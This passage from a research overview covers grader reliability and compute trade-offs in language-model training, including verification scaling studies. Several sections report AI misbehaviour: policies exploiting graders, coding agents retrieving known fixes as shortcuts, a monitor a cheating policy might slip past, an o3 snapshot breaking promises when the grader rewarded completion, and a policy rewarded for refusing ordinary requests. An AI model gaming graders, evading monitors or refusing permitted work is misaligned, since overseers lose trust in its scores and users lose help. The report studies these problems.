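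Yu, Wang and colleagues also tested the grader on 1,000 responses they had designed to fail and recorded how often it gave undeserved credit.

| Version of the grader | Accuracy on ordinary responses | Undeserved credit, no final answer | Undeserved credit, deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Grader also sees the correct values and the image | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
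| No program to check exact answers | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |

The three versions are almost equally accurate on ordinary responses, so a standard test would hardly distinguish them. The version without the program is easier to fool, but it scores slightly higher on ordinary responses.

Policies trained with the full method averaged 77.7 to 78.2 on 15 image benchmarks, depending on the training data. Policies rewarded only for the final answer averaged 76.4 to 77.4, and the original model scored 73.5. These benchmarks have reference answers, so the gain is more convincing than one based on preferences between essays. But the comparison changes the rubric, how its criteria are combined and the grader together, so it doesn't show how much the grader's training contributed.

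The researchers didn't measure how often the policies earned undeserved credit during training. It could have happened often, since deliberate attacks succeeded 18% of the time. Huang and colleagues trained a policy that learned to exploit a trick that had worked less than 18% of the time in a fixed test.

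## How should compute be split between generating and verifying?

A developer with a fixed compute budget can generate more solutions or check the existing ones more carefully. This choice comes up when a finished model answers questions, or when a developer builds a training set by sampling many solutions and keeping those a verifier accepts. In reinforcement learning, every rollout needs a reward, so grading uses part of each training step's compute.

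### What a check costs

The main alternative to a verifier is majority voting, in which a model solves a problem many times and the most common final answer is chosen. Voting takes almost no compute beyond generating the solutions, while a generative verifier also uses compute to write out each check. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods at equal compute.

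They used the same base model to solve and to verify, so compute is roughly proportional to the amount of text the model writes. If a check is r times as long as a solution, then S solutions with V checks each cost

cost = S(1 + rV)

where one unit is the cost of one solution. For their fine-tuned verifiers, Singhi and colleagues set r to 2, because they allowed up to 2,048 tokens for a check and 1,024 for a solution. Sixteen solutions with eight checks each then cost 16 × (1 + 2 × 8) = 272 units, and 256 of those units go on checking. For the same price, a developer could hold a majority vote over 272 solutions.

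Earlier comparisons counted only the number of solutions, not the compute used to check them, which makes verification look efficient. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, Llama 3.1 8B with 32 checks per solution matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions. But generating and checking a solution took 65 times as much compute as generating it alone, so verification used about 16 times as much compute as voting. Across all the numbers of checks they tried, Singhi and colleagues found that verification needed up to 8 times the compute of voting to match its accuracy, and 128 times to beat it by 3.8%.

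| Model and test | Compute to match voting | Best reported gain over voting | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | Accuracy almost doubles | 256× |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama 3.3 70B, GPQA | not stated | 2.5% | 256× |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

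Some of these gains are tiny in absolute terms. The MATH tests used 128 problems, so 1.7% is about two problems.

Voting does well on small budgets because each extra solution helps, but it stopped improving at around 128 solutions. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time. More votes make the wrong answer more certain to win, but a good verifier can still pick out the right one. This may be why hard problems gained most from verification. On the hardest level of MATH, verification improved the success rate by up to 30% relative to voting. A gain of that size would raise a 40% success rate to 52%.

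The quality of the checks also mattered. An untrained Llama verifier needed up to 16 times as much compute as the fine-tuned one to reach the same accuracy.

### How many solutions and how many checks

Once a budget is large enough for verification to pay off, the developer still has to choose S and V. Too few solutions may include no correct one, and too few checks may fail to identify it. Singhi and colleagues found the best combination at each budget C for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, and fitted two power laws:

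best number of solutions ∝ C^0.57

best number of checks per solution ∝ C^0.39

With ten times the compute budget, a developer should generate 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one 2.5 times as often. The exponents relating the number of solutions (S) and the number of checks per solution (V) to the budget add up to almost 1. This is expected when checks use most of the compute, because the total number of checks is S × V.

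Most of the compute goes on checking, even though the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of checks per solution. At r = 2, one check per solution takes two-thirds of the compute, and eight checks take 94%. In experiments with other models, it was also better to increase the number of solutions faster. However, the fit covers at most 128 solutions and 128 checks, on problems with short answers.

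### Results with reasoning models

QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from early 2025, showed the same pattern with smaller compute multiples. Voting was better at low budgets, and verification needed 4 times the compute to match it. With 16 times the compute, verification gained 2.5%, which is less than one problem on a 30-problem test.

Newer reasoning models can use much less compute to check a solution than to write one. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 36-billion-parameter ByteDance model on competitive programming. It wrote about 60,000 tokens per solution and about 10,000 per check. With r at one-sixth, 16 solutions with eight checks each take 37 units of compute instead of 272.

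Simple majority voting doesn't work for programs, because two correct programs rarely have the same text, so the model had to choose by checking its own solutions. With eight programs per problem and one check of each, it solved about 43% of 456 hard contest problems, judged by running the chosen programs on tests. Eight checks of each program raised this to 48%. The model would have solved 54% if it had chosen a correct program whenever there was one. The researchers conclude that the main limit is the verifier's ability to tell correct programs from incorrect ones, not the number of checks.

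Checks were more useful when the model could use the criticism to rewrite its program. With about 160,000 tokens per problem, repeatedly checking and rewriting one program solved 49% of the problems, compared with 45% for ranking independently written programs. Combining the two methods, with 16 programs each going through up to 16 rounds, solved 61% but used an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem, 48 times as many.

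### Verifiers that read but don't write

A conventional scoring model avoids most of the computation that a written check requires. *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer and used it on solutions from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Scoring 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 problem took 2% as much computation as generating them. One written check per solution by Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter generative verifier, took about 155% as much. The scorer needs less computation because it is smaller, writes nothing, and reads only the final write-up, without the long reasoning before it.

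The scorer was worse than voting when it simply picked the highest-scoring solution, since one overrated solution is enough to mislead it. Montgomery and colleagues therefore combined scores with votes in two ways. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all solutions that share an answer. Pessimistic verification averages them and subtracts a penalty that is larger for rare answers:

value of an answer = mean score − 0.5 × log N ÷ (number of solutions with that answer + 1)

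Here N is the total number of solutions. The table applies each method to six made-up solutions.

| Final answer | Scores | Votes | Highest score | Sum of scores | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 | **3** | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.01 |
| 15 | 0.9, 0.8 | 2 | 0.9 | **1.7** | **0.55** |
| 9 | 0.95 | 1 | **0.95** | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Majority voting gives 12, and choosing the highest-scoring answer gives 9. Both combined methods give 15, which appears more than once and has consistently high scores.

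On real problems, the combined methods did best on all four tests. The table shows accuracy with 32 solutions per problem, measured against known answers.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, no selection | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Majority voting | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Highest score | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
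| Weighted voting | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

Most of the improvement over a single solution comes from voting. The scorer adds another 0.8 to 2.5 points, which is worthwhile because it takes only 2% more compute.

Montgomery and colleagues also compared the combined methods with Heimdall at equal compute on AIME 2025. The combined methods scored 2.5 points higher with half the compute needed to generate 32 solutions, and 6.1 points higher with a quarter of it. They stayed ahead up to the compute needed for about 35 solutions, even when Heimdall used its best setting of two checks per solution. Above that budget, extra solutions added little and Heimdall's written checks scored higher. The combined methods could also suit a developer filtering a large training set, as long as the solutions end in answers that a program can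 compare.

### When a search relies on a weak verifier

A verifier-guided search, like the one Chen, Lu and colleagues studied, saves compute by dropping weak partial solutions early, but it can't recover a good one after dropping it. In Yu, Li and Wang (2025), *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, the search generated eight continuations of each partial solution and selected again at every step.

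The researchers measured how often the search produced at least one correct finished solution and compared this with sampling the same number of solutions independently. The table shows the search's lead in percentage points for DeepSeekMath 7B with a verifier that predicts whether a partial solution will end in the right answer.

| MATH problems | One finished solution | 32 finished solutions |
|---|---|---|
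| Easiest level | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Hardest level | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Hardest level, left out of the training data | +1.2 | −32.8 |

The search helped when it produced only one solution but hurt when it produced 32, especially on hard or unfamiliar problems. The same happened with process reward models. The comparison even favours the search, which generates several times as much text per finished solution because it discards most continuations.

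Verifier errors caused most of the failures. Across models and datasets, 77% to 89% of failed searches had one or more promising partial solutions at some step but dropped them all. These errors add up over a long solution. If a verifier has a 97% chance of keeping at least one promising partial solution at each step, it still loses them all in 26% of ten-step solutions (1 − 0.97¹⁰).

These results are consistent with the finding that verification helps most on hard problems. Singhi and colleagues used their verifier to rank finished solutions, so one bad check couldn't remove all the correct ones. The comparison also favors independent sampling, which gets credit for any correct solution among the 32, even though someone would still have to find it. The models have 7 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, and a stronger verifier might avoid the problem for longer.

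### The cost of grading rollouts

In training, the number of checks grows with the number of rollouts. Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *FABSVer*, count the outputs that models have to generate. With N prompts, k rollouts per prompt and m checks per rollout, the total is

outputs = N × k × (1 + m)

In a step with 128 prompts and eight rollouts each, adding one check per rollout raises the number of outputs from 1,024 to 2,048. The added compute depends on the length of the checks and the size of the grader. Rollouts also require compute beyond generating the text, because the developer has to update the policy on them, while a frozen grader needs no updates.

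If the policy is also learning to check its own work, it can write its solution and its verdict on it in one output. Pan, Bao and colleagues trained models this way in 51% to 71% of the GPU-hours that a method with separate checks needed. For a 7-billion-parameter model, training took 244 GPU-hours instead of 384.

A separate reasoning judge can use as many machines as the policy. In the Meta and Yale study *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, the policy ran on four machines with eight A100 GPUs each, and the judge ran on another four. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or 7,680 GPU-hours, half of them for the judge. The reported training times imply that training a reasoning judge took roughly 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours. Running the judge therefore took more compute than training it, even for a single policy.

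Comparing rollouts in pairs takes far more compute, since a group of eight requires 28 comparisons. Training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long on the same hardware, so the Meta and Yale team didn't run larger pairwise experiments.

Formal proof checking can also take longer than the rest of a training step. In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) developed the method Gupta and Joshi describe, which translates a policy's most common answer into Lean and tries to prove it. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, a training step graded against an answer key took about 100 seconds. Lean checks added about 200 seconds, while a 72-billion-parameter judge added about 80. Both graders checked only one answer for each of the 128 problems. Checking a different answer from every rollout would have required eight times as many checks.

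These times are for a worst case in which every answer is new. The system stores its verdicts and can reuse them when the same answers come up again. Chen, Fu and colleagues expect the time per step to approach that of using an answer key, but they don't report times measured later in training.

The slower check led to better policies. Averaged over nine benchmarks, three policies trained with Lean scored 35.4, 31.9 and 43.9, while those trained with the judge scored 34.0, 30.9 and 41.6. But the Lean method also used a substitute reward when it couldn't prove an answer. When the researchers replaced this with a reward of zero, the averages fell to 33.5, 30.6 and 43.2. Two of the three policies then scored below those trained with the judge, so the proof checks alone don't explain the improvement.

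### Why pay for verification at all?

Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) prove in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* that, under certain conditions, methods that use a verifier in training or search get better results than training the policy to imitate successful solutions, given the same amount of data and compute. Imitation lets a developer avoid grading rollouts, but its disadvantage grows as the model's solutions get longer.

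One of the proof's two conditions is that correct solutions vary widely, for example in length and style. A model trained by imitation has to learn to reproduce this variety, even though much of it is unrelated to correctness, while a model trained on rewards needs only to find some way of solving the problem.

The other condition is that the model's rewards vary enough that some attempts score clearly above its average. If a model almost never solves a problem, a verifier has almost no correct solutions to reward.

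Setlur and colleagues also found an advantage for verification in mathematics experiments with models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Their result is a reason to use some compute for verification, but it doesn't show how much to use. It also concerns verifiers accurate enough to guide the model, and the policies trained by Tiwari and colleagues clearly didn't have such verifiers.

### Learning to verify first

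Compute spent on verification can also improve the policy directly. Zhang, Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach their model to judge programs before training it to write them. The model learned from about 160,000 programs written in earlier training runs and received a reward of 1 whenever its verdict matched the test results.

Over 420 steps, the model's accuracy as a verifier rose to about 89%. It recognised about 96% of correct programs from the start, so most of the improvement came from accepting fewer wrong ones. The share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 78% to 89%.

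The researchers then trained this model to write programs. It solved about 38% of the test problems with one attempt each, while a model trained only to write programs levelled off at about 33%. Both averaged about 70,000 tokens per answer, and the model that had learned to verify first was also more accurate at shorter lengths.

Verification training seems to have made the model more reliable without widening the range of problems it could solve. It raised the model's success rate with one attempt from about 20% to 26%, before any reinforcement learning on writing programs. With 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 57% to 59% of the problems at least once both before and after verification training. Later training on writing programs raised that share to 73%.

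This comparison holds answer length constant, but not total training compute. The verification stage used extra compute, though probably a modest amount. Checks were about 10,000 tokens long, so 420 steps of verification generated about as much text as 60 steps of writing 70,000-token answers. The earlier training runs that supplied the 160,000 programs also used compute, and a developer without such runs would need that compute as well.

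Long rollouts alone take a lot of compute. At an average of 100,000 tokens per answer, one training step took about four hours on 256 A100 GPUs, or roughly 1,000 GPU-hours. When each step takes that much compute, a short verification stage that improves every later step could easily be worthwhile, but the evidence is one result from one model on programming problems.

### Dividing a training budget

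Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, fitted rules for dividing a budget of rollouts, using about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments. The budget is

number of rollouts = problems per step × rollouts per problem × number of steps

The best number of rollouts per problem increased with the compute budget and then levelled off. In one setting, using more than 512 rollouts per problem had no further benefit. More rollouts mainly made the policy more consistent on easy problems, while on hard ones they helped it find rare correct solutions.

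These rules leave out the compute used for grading, because the reward was just a 0 or 1 for each rollout. A grader that uses the same amount of compute on every rollout would have the same effect as a smaller compute budget, so the rules might still apply. A pairwise grader would change the trade-off, because the compute it needs grows with the square of the group size. Comparing every pair among 512 rollouts takes 130,816 judgements per problem.

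In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (July 2026) held total compute roughly constant and divided it between generating rollouts, updating the policy and running the reward model. They trained Qwen2.5 policies of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems only. Larger policies got fewer updates for the same budget, with the 7-billion-parameter policy getting about a fifth as many as the smallest.

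For the 3-billion-parameter policy, the runs with the highest training reward spent about 72% of their compute on updates when rules supplied the reward, and 44–45% when process reward models did. A change in how compute is counted is enough to produce this difference, so it doesn't show that a policy needs fewer updates when it gets richer feedback.

By Wilhelm and Kao's formula, a 7-billion-parameter reward model uses 7/3 times as much compute to process a rollout as a 3-billion-parameter policy uses to generate it. Suppose a run with rule-based rewards uses 72 units of compute on updates and 28 on rollouts. Adding the reward model adds about 65 units (28 × 7/3), so the updates' share of the total falls from 72% to 44% (72/165), even though the ratio of rollouts to updates hasn't changed. Wilhelm and Kao caution against taking the lower share to mean that process reward models require less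 learning.

The feedback that took more compute made little difference to accuracy. With a process reward model, the best policy answered 71.4% of 500 test questions correctly, compared with 70.8% for a reward based only on the final answer, a difference of three questions. The best split of compute also depended on how success was measured. Accuracy was often highest in the runs with the most updates, while a judge of reasoning quality gave higher ratings to runs with fewer updates.

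Neither study gives a fitted rule for dividing training compute between rollouts and grading. Cheng and colleagues treat grading as using no compute, and Wilhelm and Kao say they don't claim a general best split. Wilhelm and Kao fitted curves to predict reward from the share of compute spent on updates, but predicting the average reward worked better on runs left out of the fit. They also sampled only two rollouts per prompt, so in many groups both rollouts may have had the same reward, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from.

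When grading errors are random, a developer can roughly estimate how many extra rollouts would match a gain in grader accuracy. Suppose half of the rollouts are correct, and the grader is as likely to pass an incorrect rollout as to fail a correct one. The average training signal is then proportional to J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, while the noise in each rollout's advantage stays about the same. The number of rollouts needed for an equally clear signal is therefore proportional to 1/J². Cutting both error rates from 15% to 5% raises J from 0.7 to 0.9, which helps as much as collecting about 65% more rollouts (0.9² ÷ 0.7² = 1.65).

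By this estimate, the better grader is worth using if it adds less than 65% to the compute for a training step. If grading takes as much compute as the rest of the step, generating more rollouts is the better use of that compute. The estimate fails for errors that the policy can learn to repeat, because more rollouts also give the policy more chances to find them.

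## Does the ability to verify keep pace with the ability to generate?

Checking an answer often takes less work than finding it. If that holds for the tasks developers care about, a model can grade a policy as capable as itself, or somewhat more capable, and graders should keep up as policies improve. DeepSeek-V4's developers rely on this when they let the policy grade its own answers. But the difference in difficulty depends heavily on the task.

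### A sudoku, a proof and a research plan

Suppose a 4 × 4 sudoku has ten empty cells. Each cell could hold one of four numbers, so there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, ways to fill them in. Checking a finished grid takes 12 steps, because each of the four rows, four columns and four blocks must contain every number once. Larger grids can be filled in vastly more ways, but checking them is still quick.

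A proof is harder to check. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) discusses a problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line rotates around one point of a set until it meets another point, which becomes the new pivot. Contestants had to show that some choice of starting point and line makes every point a pivot infinitely often. Only a handful succeeded, although the proof fits in a few sentences.

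Reading those sentences is much quicker than finding them, but the reader still has to do some mathematics. Xiang and colleagues print a version that includes, without explanation, the step that two parallel lines split the points in the same way. This holds because the number of points on each side of the rotating line stays the same when the pivot changes. A grader that can't work this out can't tell whether the step is sound. The chance of misjudging at least one step grows with the length of the proof. A grader that judges each step correctly 99% of the time has a 37% chance of judging 100 steps without an error (0.99¹⁰⁰).

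Grading a research plan may be no easier than writing one. A grader can check that the plan is clear and affordable, but the plan's value depends on results that may take months to arrive. Until then, the grader has to predict which ideas will work, which is much of the skill needed to write a good plan. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, concludes that the difficulty of verifying what agents did often limits their training more than raw capability does.

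### Putting a number on the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the comparison into a quantity that researchers can measure. A generator f writes outputs and a verifier g scores them. The generation-verification gap is the improvement from using those scores:

gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g's scores) − J(f)

Here J is the average true quality of the outputs. Reweighting multiplies each output's probability by a weight that depends on its score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The simplest weights are 1 for outputs that the verifier accepts and 0 for the rest.

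Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time and, as a verifier, accepts 80% of its correct solutions and 20% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 solutions, it keeps 24 correct and 14 wrong ones, so accuracy among the kept solutions is 24/38, or 63%. The gap is the increase in accuracy, 33 percentage points. If the model accepted correct and wrong solutions at the same rate, the gap would be zero.

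A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, however well it verifies. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each problem by the largest improvement possible and then averages over the problems:

relative gap = (accuracy after filtering − accuracy before) ÷ (1 − accuracy before)

In the example, this is 33 ÷ 70, or 47%.

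### What grew with compute and what didn't

Song and colleagues measured these gaps in Llama, Qwen and Yi models from 2023 and 2024 that had only been pre-trained. Each model wrote 128 answers per problem and checked each answer once. On mathematics problems with known answers, the smallest models had a gap of zero or less with nearly every checking method, even though they solved some of the problems.

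Among larger models, the relative gap grew with pre-training compute when the verifier reasoned in text and then gave a score from 1 to 10. Each tenfold increase in compute added roughly the same amount to the gap, though that amount differed between model families. Song and colleagues present this trend as a conjecture. It is the most encouraging result for the optimistic argument, because larger models could then remove a larger share of their own remaining errors.

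The absolute gap showed no such trend. With one method, the gap was 5.3 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model and 2.4 points for the 72-billion-parameter model. The larger model makes fewer mistakes, so it has less to gain from removing them.

Song and colleagues also used different models as generator and verifier, and found that the gap rose with verifier size and fell with generator size. They attribute the fall to errors becoming harder to detect, although a better generator also leaves less room for improvement. When a small model verified a larger one's answers, the gap wasn't always positive, so a developer can't assume that an old grader will still help a newer policy.

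Trivia and sudoku gave very different results. The table shows accuracy before filtering and the absolute gap in percentage points for three Qwen2 models.

| Model | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7B | 29.1% | +0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72B | 41.5% | +0.3 | 8.8% | +17.0 |

On trivia questions, model size made almost no difference to the gap between generation and verification. These questions depend on recall, so checking an answer gives the model little new information. On 4 × 4 sudokus, filtering nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy but did nothing for the smaller ones, even though a computer program can check a grid in 12 steps. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models' pre-training data included examples of people checking mathematics but not sudokus.

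The gap also shrinks when a model trains on answers it has graded itself. Song and colleagues had Qwen1.5 models grade their own answers, fine-tuned them on the ones they accepted, and repeated the process. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and about as quickly for the 72-billion-parameter model as for the 7-billion-parameter one. Without new information from outside, repeated self-grading therefore stopped providing a useful signal. The models also became less likely to find a correct answer at least once in many attempts, possibly because they had rejected rare correct answers and settled on common wrong ones.

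### Recognising a fact before recalling it

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied how the gap arises for facts. They invented facts, such as a cure for a fictional disease, so that no model could already have been trained on them. They then trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on sentences that stated the facts in different ways.

All the models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. In most cases the gap closed with further training. When training moved on to unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly. Larger models kept more of their ability to recognise the original facts.

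Davidson and colleagues also changed the answer for each fact and continued training. The models then gave the new answer when asked the question, but accepted both the old and new answers when asked to verify them. The training data had included no statement that the old answer was now wrong. A grader that behaved this way would reward an outdated answer as readily as a current one.

To see whether large commercial models behave similarly, Davidson and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 families on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When shown a proposed score, it accepted right ones 80% of the time and rejected wrong ones 88% of the time. Given one right and one wrong score to judge separately, it would accept only the right one in about 70% of cases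 (0.80 × 0.88), only the wrong one in about 2%, both in about 10% and neither in about 18%.

The 50% can't be compared directly with the two verification figures, because guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right but almost none of the scores. But the order matched that of the controlled experiment. Both abilities were poor for facts that few sources mention, verification was ahead for facts with moderate coverage, and generation caught up for well-covered facts. More reasoning didn't close the gap between the two. Smaller versions of the same models had wider gaps, and their ability to reject incorrect statements fell more than their ability to accept correct ones, so they would tend to be lenient graders.

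This seems to conflict with the near-zero gap that Song and colleagues found on trivia, but Davidson and colleagues supplied the right and wrong answers themselves, while Song and colleagues had each model check its own answers. A model that has learned something false may both write the false answer and accept it, and a policy that grades itself runs the same risk.

### The case against a fixed reward

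*The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen team, 2026) argues that checking a solution used to be easier than producing one, but that this is reversing for coding agents, models that write and edit software over many steps. These agents can now easily produce complicated programs that look right but are hard to check reliably.

The argument is that people rarely state everything they want, and often notice a missing requirement only when they see a program that violates it, so any test or rubric captures only part of their intention. Training then pushes the policy towards whatever the test or rubric gets wrong, and the mismatch grows as the policy improves. The conclusion is that no fixed reward function stays effective as policies become more capable, and that developers must keep rebuilding their verifiers.

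In the team's view, a good verifier works at scale, reflects what the user wants, and is hard to game. Software tests work at scale and are fairly hard to game, but they check little of what the user wants. Language-model judges also work at scale and check more of it, but a strong policy can exploit them. Expert reviewers are good at judging what the user wants and are hard to game, but nobody can hire enough of them.

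The team tried four ways of building a reward.

| Task | Source of the reward | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing software | Tests, plus a monitor that penalises shortcuts | Success without flagged shortcuts rose from 40.2% to 60.5% |
| Building web pages | Judge that sees the page in use | Score from human evaluators rose from 78 to 84 |
| Everyday coding requests | Users' replies to the agent | Success on SWE-bench Verified was 59.8%, against 54.2% with ordinary fine-tuning |
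| Writing a whole project | Agent that inspects and tests the code | Score of 23.5, against 21.6 with the same amount of randomly chosen data |

The software-repair experiment gives the most direct evidence of gaming. Some agents looked up the original fix instead of working it out. Attempts that retrieved parts of a known solution passed the tests 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts. The monitor checked the agent's full record of commands, file accesses and network use, and reduced the reward when it found this. The developers updated the monitor's list of shortcuts during training.

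Agents trained without the monitor passed the tests on 68.8% of tasks, but in 28.6% they had used a flagged shortcut. Agents trained with it passed 61.1%, nearly all without a flagged shortcut. A developer who looked only at the tests would have preferred the policy that cheated more. However, the same monitor defined shortcuts in training and counted them in the evaluation, so a policy that had learned to cheat in ways the monitor missed would have appeared not to cheat.

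To evaluate a web page interactively, a model plans a list of clicks and keystrokes, a program carries them out in a real browser, and a judge scores the recording. Judges that saw only code and still screenshots rewarded ever longer code, while policies trained with the interactive judge wrote code of stable length and scored higher on new tasks. In the same team's tests, a screenshot judge that used rubrics ranked eight models much as human evaluators did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but agreed with them on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. Reinforcement learning depends on individual comparisons, so a judge's accuracy at ranking models is a poor guide to its value in training.

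The user-feedback experiment used about 125,000 sessions between the company's engineers and a coding assistant. A language model labelled each reply as approval, rejection or neither, so the feedback still depended on a model's interpretation. Only 3.5% of replies were positive, since satisfied users usually move on to the next request, while 20% were negative. Training pushed the policy away from the parts of a session that users had rejected.

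In the last experiment, an agent turned a project's specification into a checklist, wrote its own tests and scored the code. Early versions often read the code without running it, and some repaired the program before grading it. With better instructions, the agent picked the best of up to four projects on 67.4% of tasks, up from 57.9%, as measured by the projects' original tests. Another round of detailed rules lowered the share to 59.6%. Even Claude Opus 4.7, the best grader of the four models compared, picked correctly only 70.4% of the time. Training on all the data beat training on only the half or so that passed the filter (24.8 against 23.5).

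These results show that better verifiers help and that a policy can outgrow a particular test suite, but not that every fixed reward must fail. The team fine-tuned models on the user feedback and on the whole-project data, so those two experiments don't show what a policy would do under long reinforcement learning. The team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide for every possible program whether it behaves as intended. But a grader doesn't have to handle every possible program. It can reject any program that doesn't come with a formal proof, though someone still has to state the intention correctly.

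### Do stronger policies find more errors?

If policies outpace graders, a larger policy should exploit the same grader more, but the direct evidence is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In Raychev and colleagues' short-story experiments, larger policies peaked earlier under the same reasoning judge. Mahmoud and colleagues found similar exploitation rates for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. These studies differ in task, grader, training method and measure of exploitation, so it isn't clear which difference explains their disagreement. None includes a policy near the current frontier.

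Enlarging the grader along with the policy isn't a reliable solution either. In *EvoLM* (2026), a judge with 0.6 billion parameters had 34.0% accuracy on the JudgeBench test set, and one with 14 billion had 62.3%. But the best 8-billion-parameter policy was trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge. It averaged 69.3%, compared with 66.5% to 69.0% for policies trained with larger judges.

Another reason for caution comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tests frontier models on its own staff's tasks and grades the results by the standard it applies to people. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on tasks that included planning research projects. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met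 the standard expected of an employee. The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

A model can be right to prefer its own output, but here Epoch's graders had judged the human work to be better, so the models were wrong. They may favour their own style, or they may be unable to recognise what the human work did well. Either way, a policy trained on its own verdicts would be rewarded for the worse work, and those rewards would do little to move it towards the better version.

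### Learning what the grader wants

A policy can also become better at predicting its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied snapshots from one training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The researchers made what the developers intend differ from what the grader rewards, because when these agree, a model that follows the developers' intent behaves identically to one that follows the grader.

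They fine-tuned two copies of each snapshot on different sets of invented documents, thousands in all. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty; in the other's, these preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
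|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot's honesty depended almost entirely on what it had learned about the grader. Højmark and colleagues found the same average upward trend across 14 coding evaluations where the conflict was over harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. When they tested conflicts between users and the company's leadership and left the grader out, the results changed comparatively little during training.

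The evidence comes from one run, and its strength varied between evaluations. The documents may have affected behaviour, because both sets made the early snapshot break fewer promises. But the result raises a problem that a more accurate grader wouldn't fix. If a policy acts on what it expects the grader to reward, good scores show that it predicted the grader well, but they are weaker evidence of what it will do when no grader is present or when it expects a weak one.

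### When the strongest judge is the reference

Measuring whether graders keep pace with generators requires a reference more reliable than the grader. A short program can check sudokus. For open-ended work, researchers usually use the strongest available model as the reference, which is reasonable when the grader has 8 billion parameters. When the grader is itself the strongest model, there is no stronger model to compare it with, and comparing it with itself would show 100% agreement no matter how often it is wrong.

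Comparing two frontier judges doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they make exactly the same errors, they always agree. A rise in agreement from 82% to 100% could therefore mean that both judges became perfect or that they began making the same mistakes. The second is realistic, because Hossain and colleagues measured strongly correlated errors in three frontier models.

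A new policy's scores from the reference are just as ambiguous. If they stop rising, the policy may have stopped improving, or the reference may no longer detect the improvements. If they keep rising, the policy may be better, or it may have learned to produce answers that the reference overrates, like the Llama policy that scored highly for refusing ordinary requests.

Researchers can still measure whether verification keeps pace with generation on tasks where they know the truth and hide it from the grader, such as problems with exact answers, texts with planted errors, or experiments whose results are already in. They can also have small models grade larger ones, use the strongest model as the reference, and measure how the error changes with model size. Extending such a trend to the frontier assumes that the strongest policies will fail in the same ways as weaker ones. The difference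 between the early and late o3 snapshots is a reason to doubt that.

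## Can the grader be improved during training?

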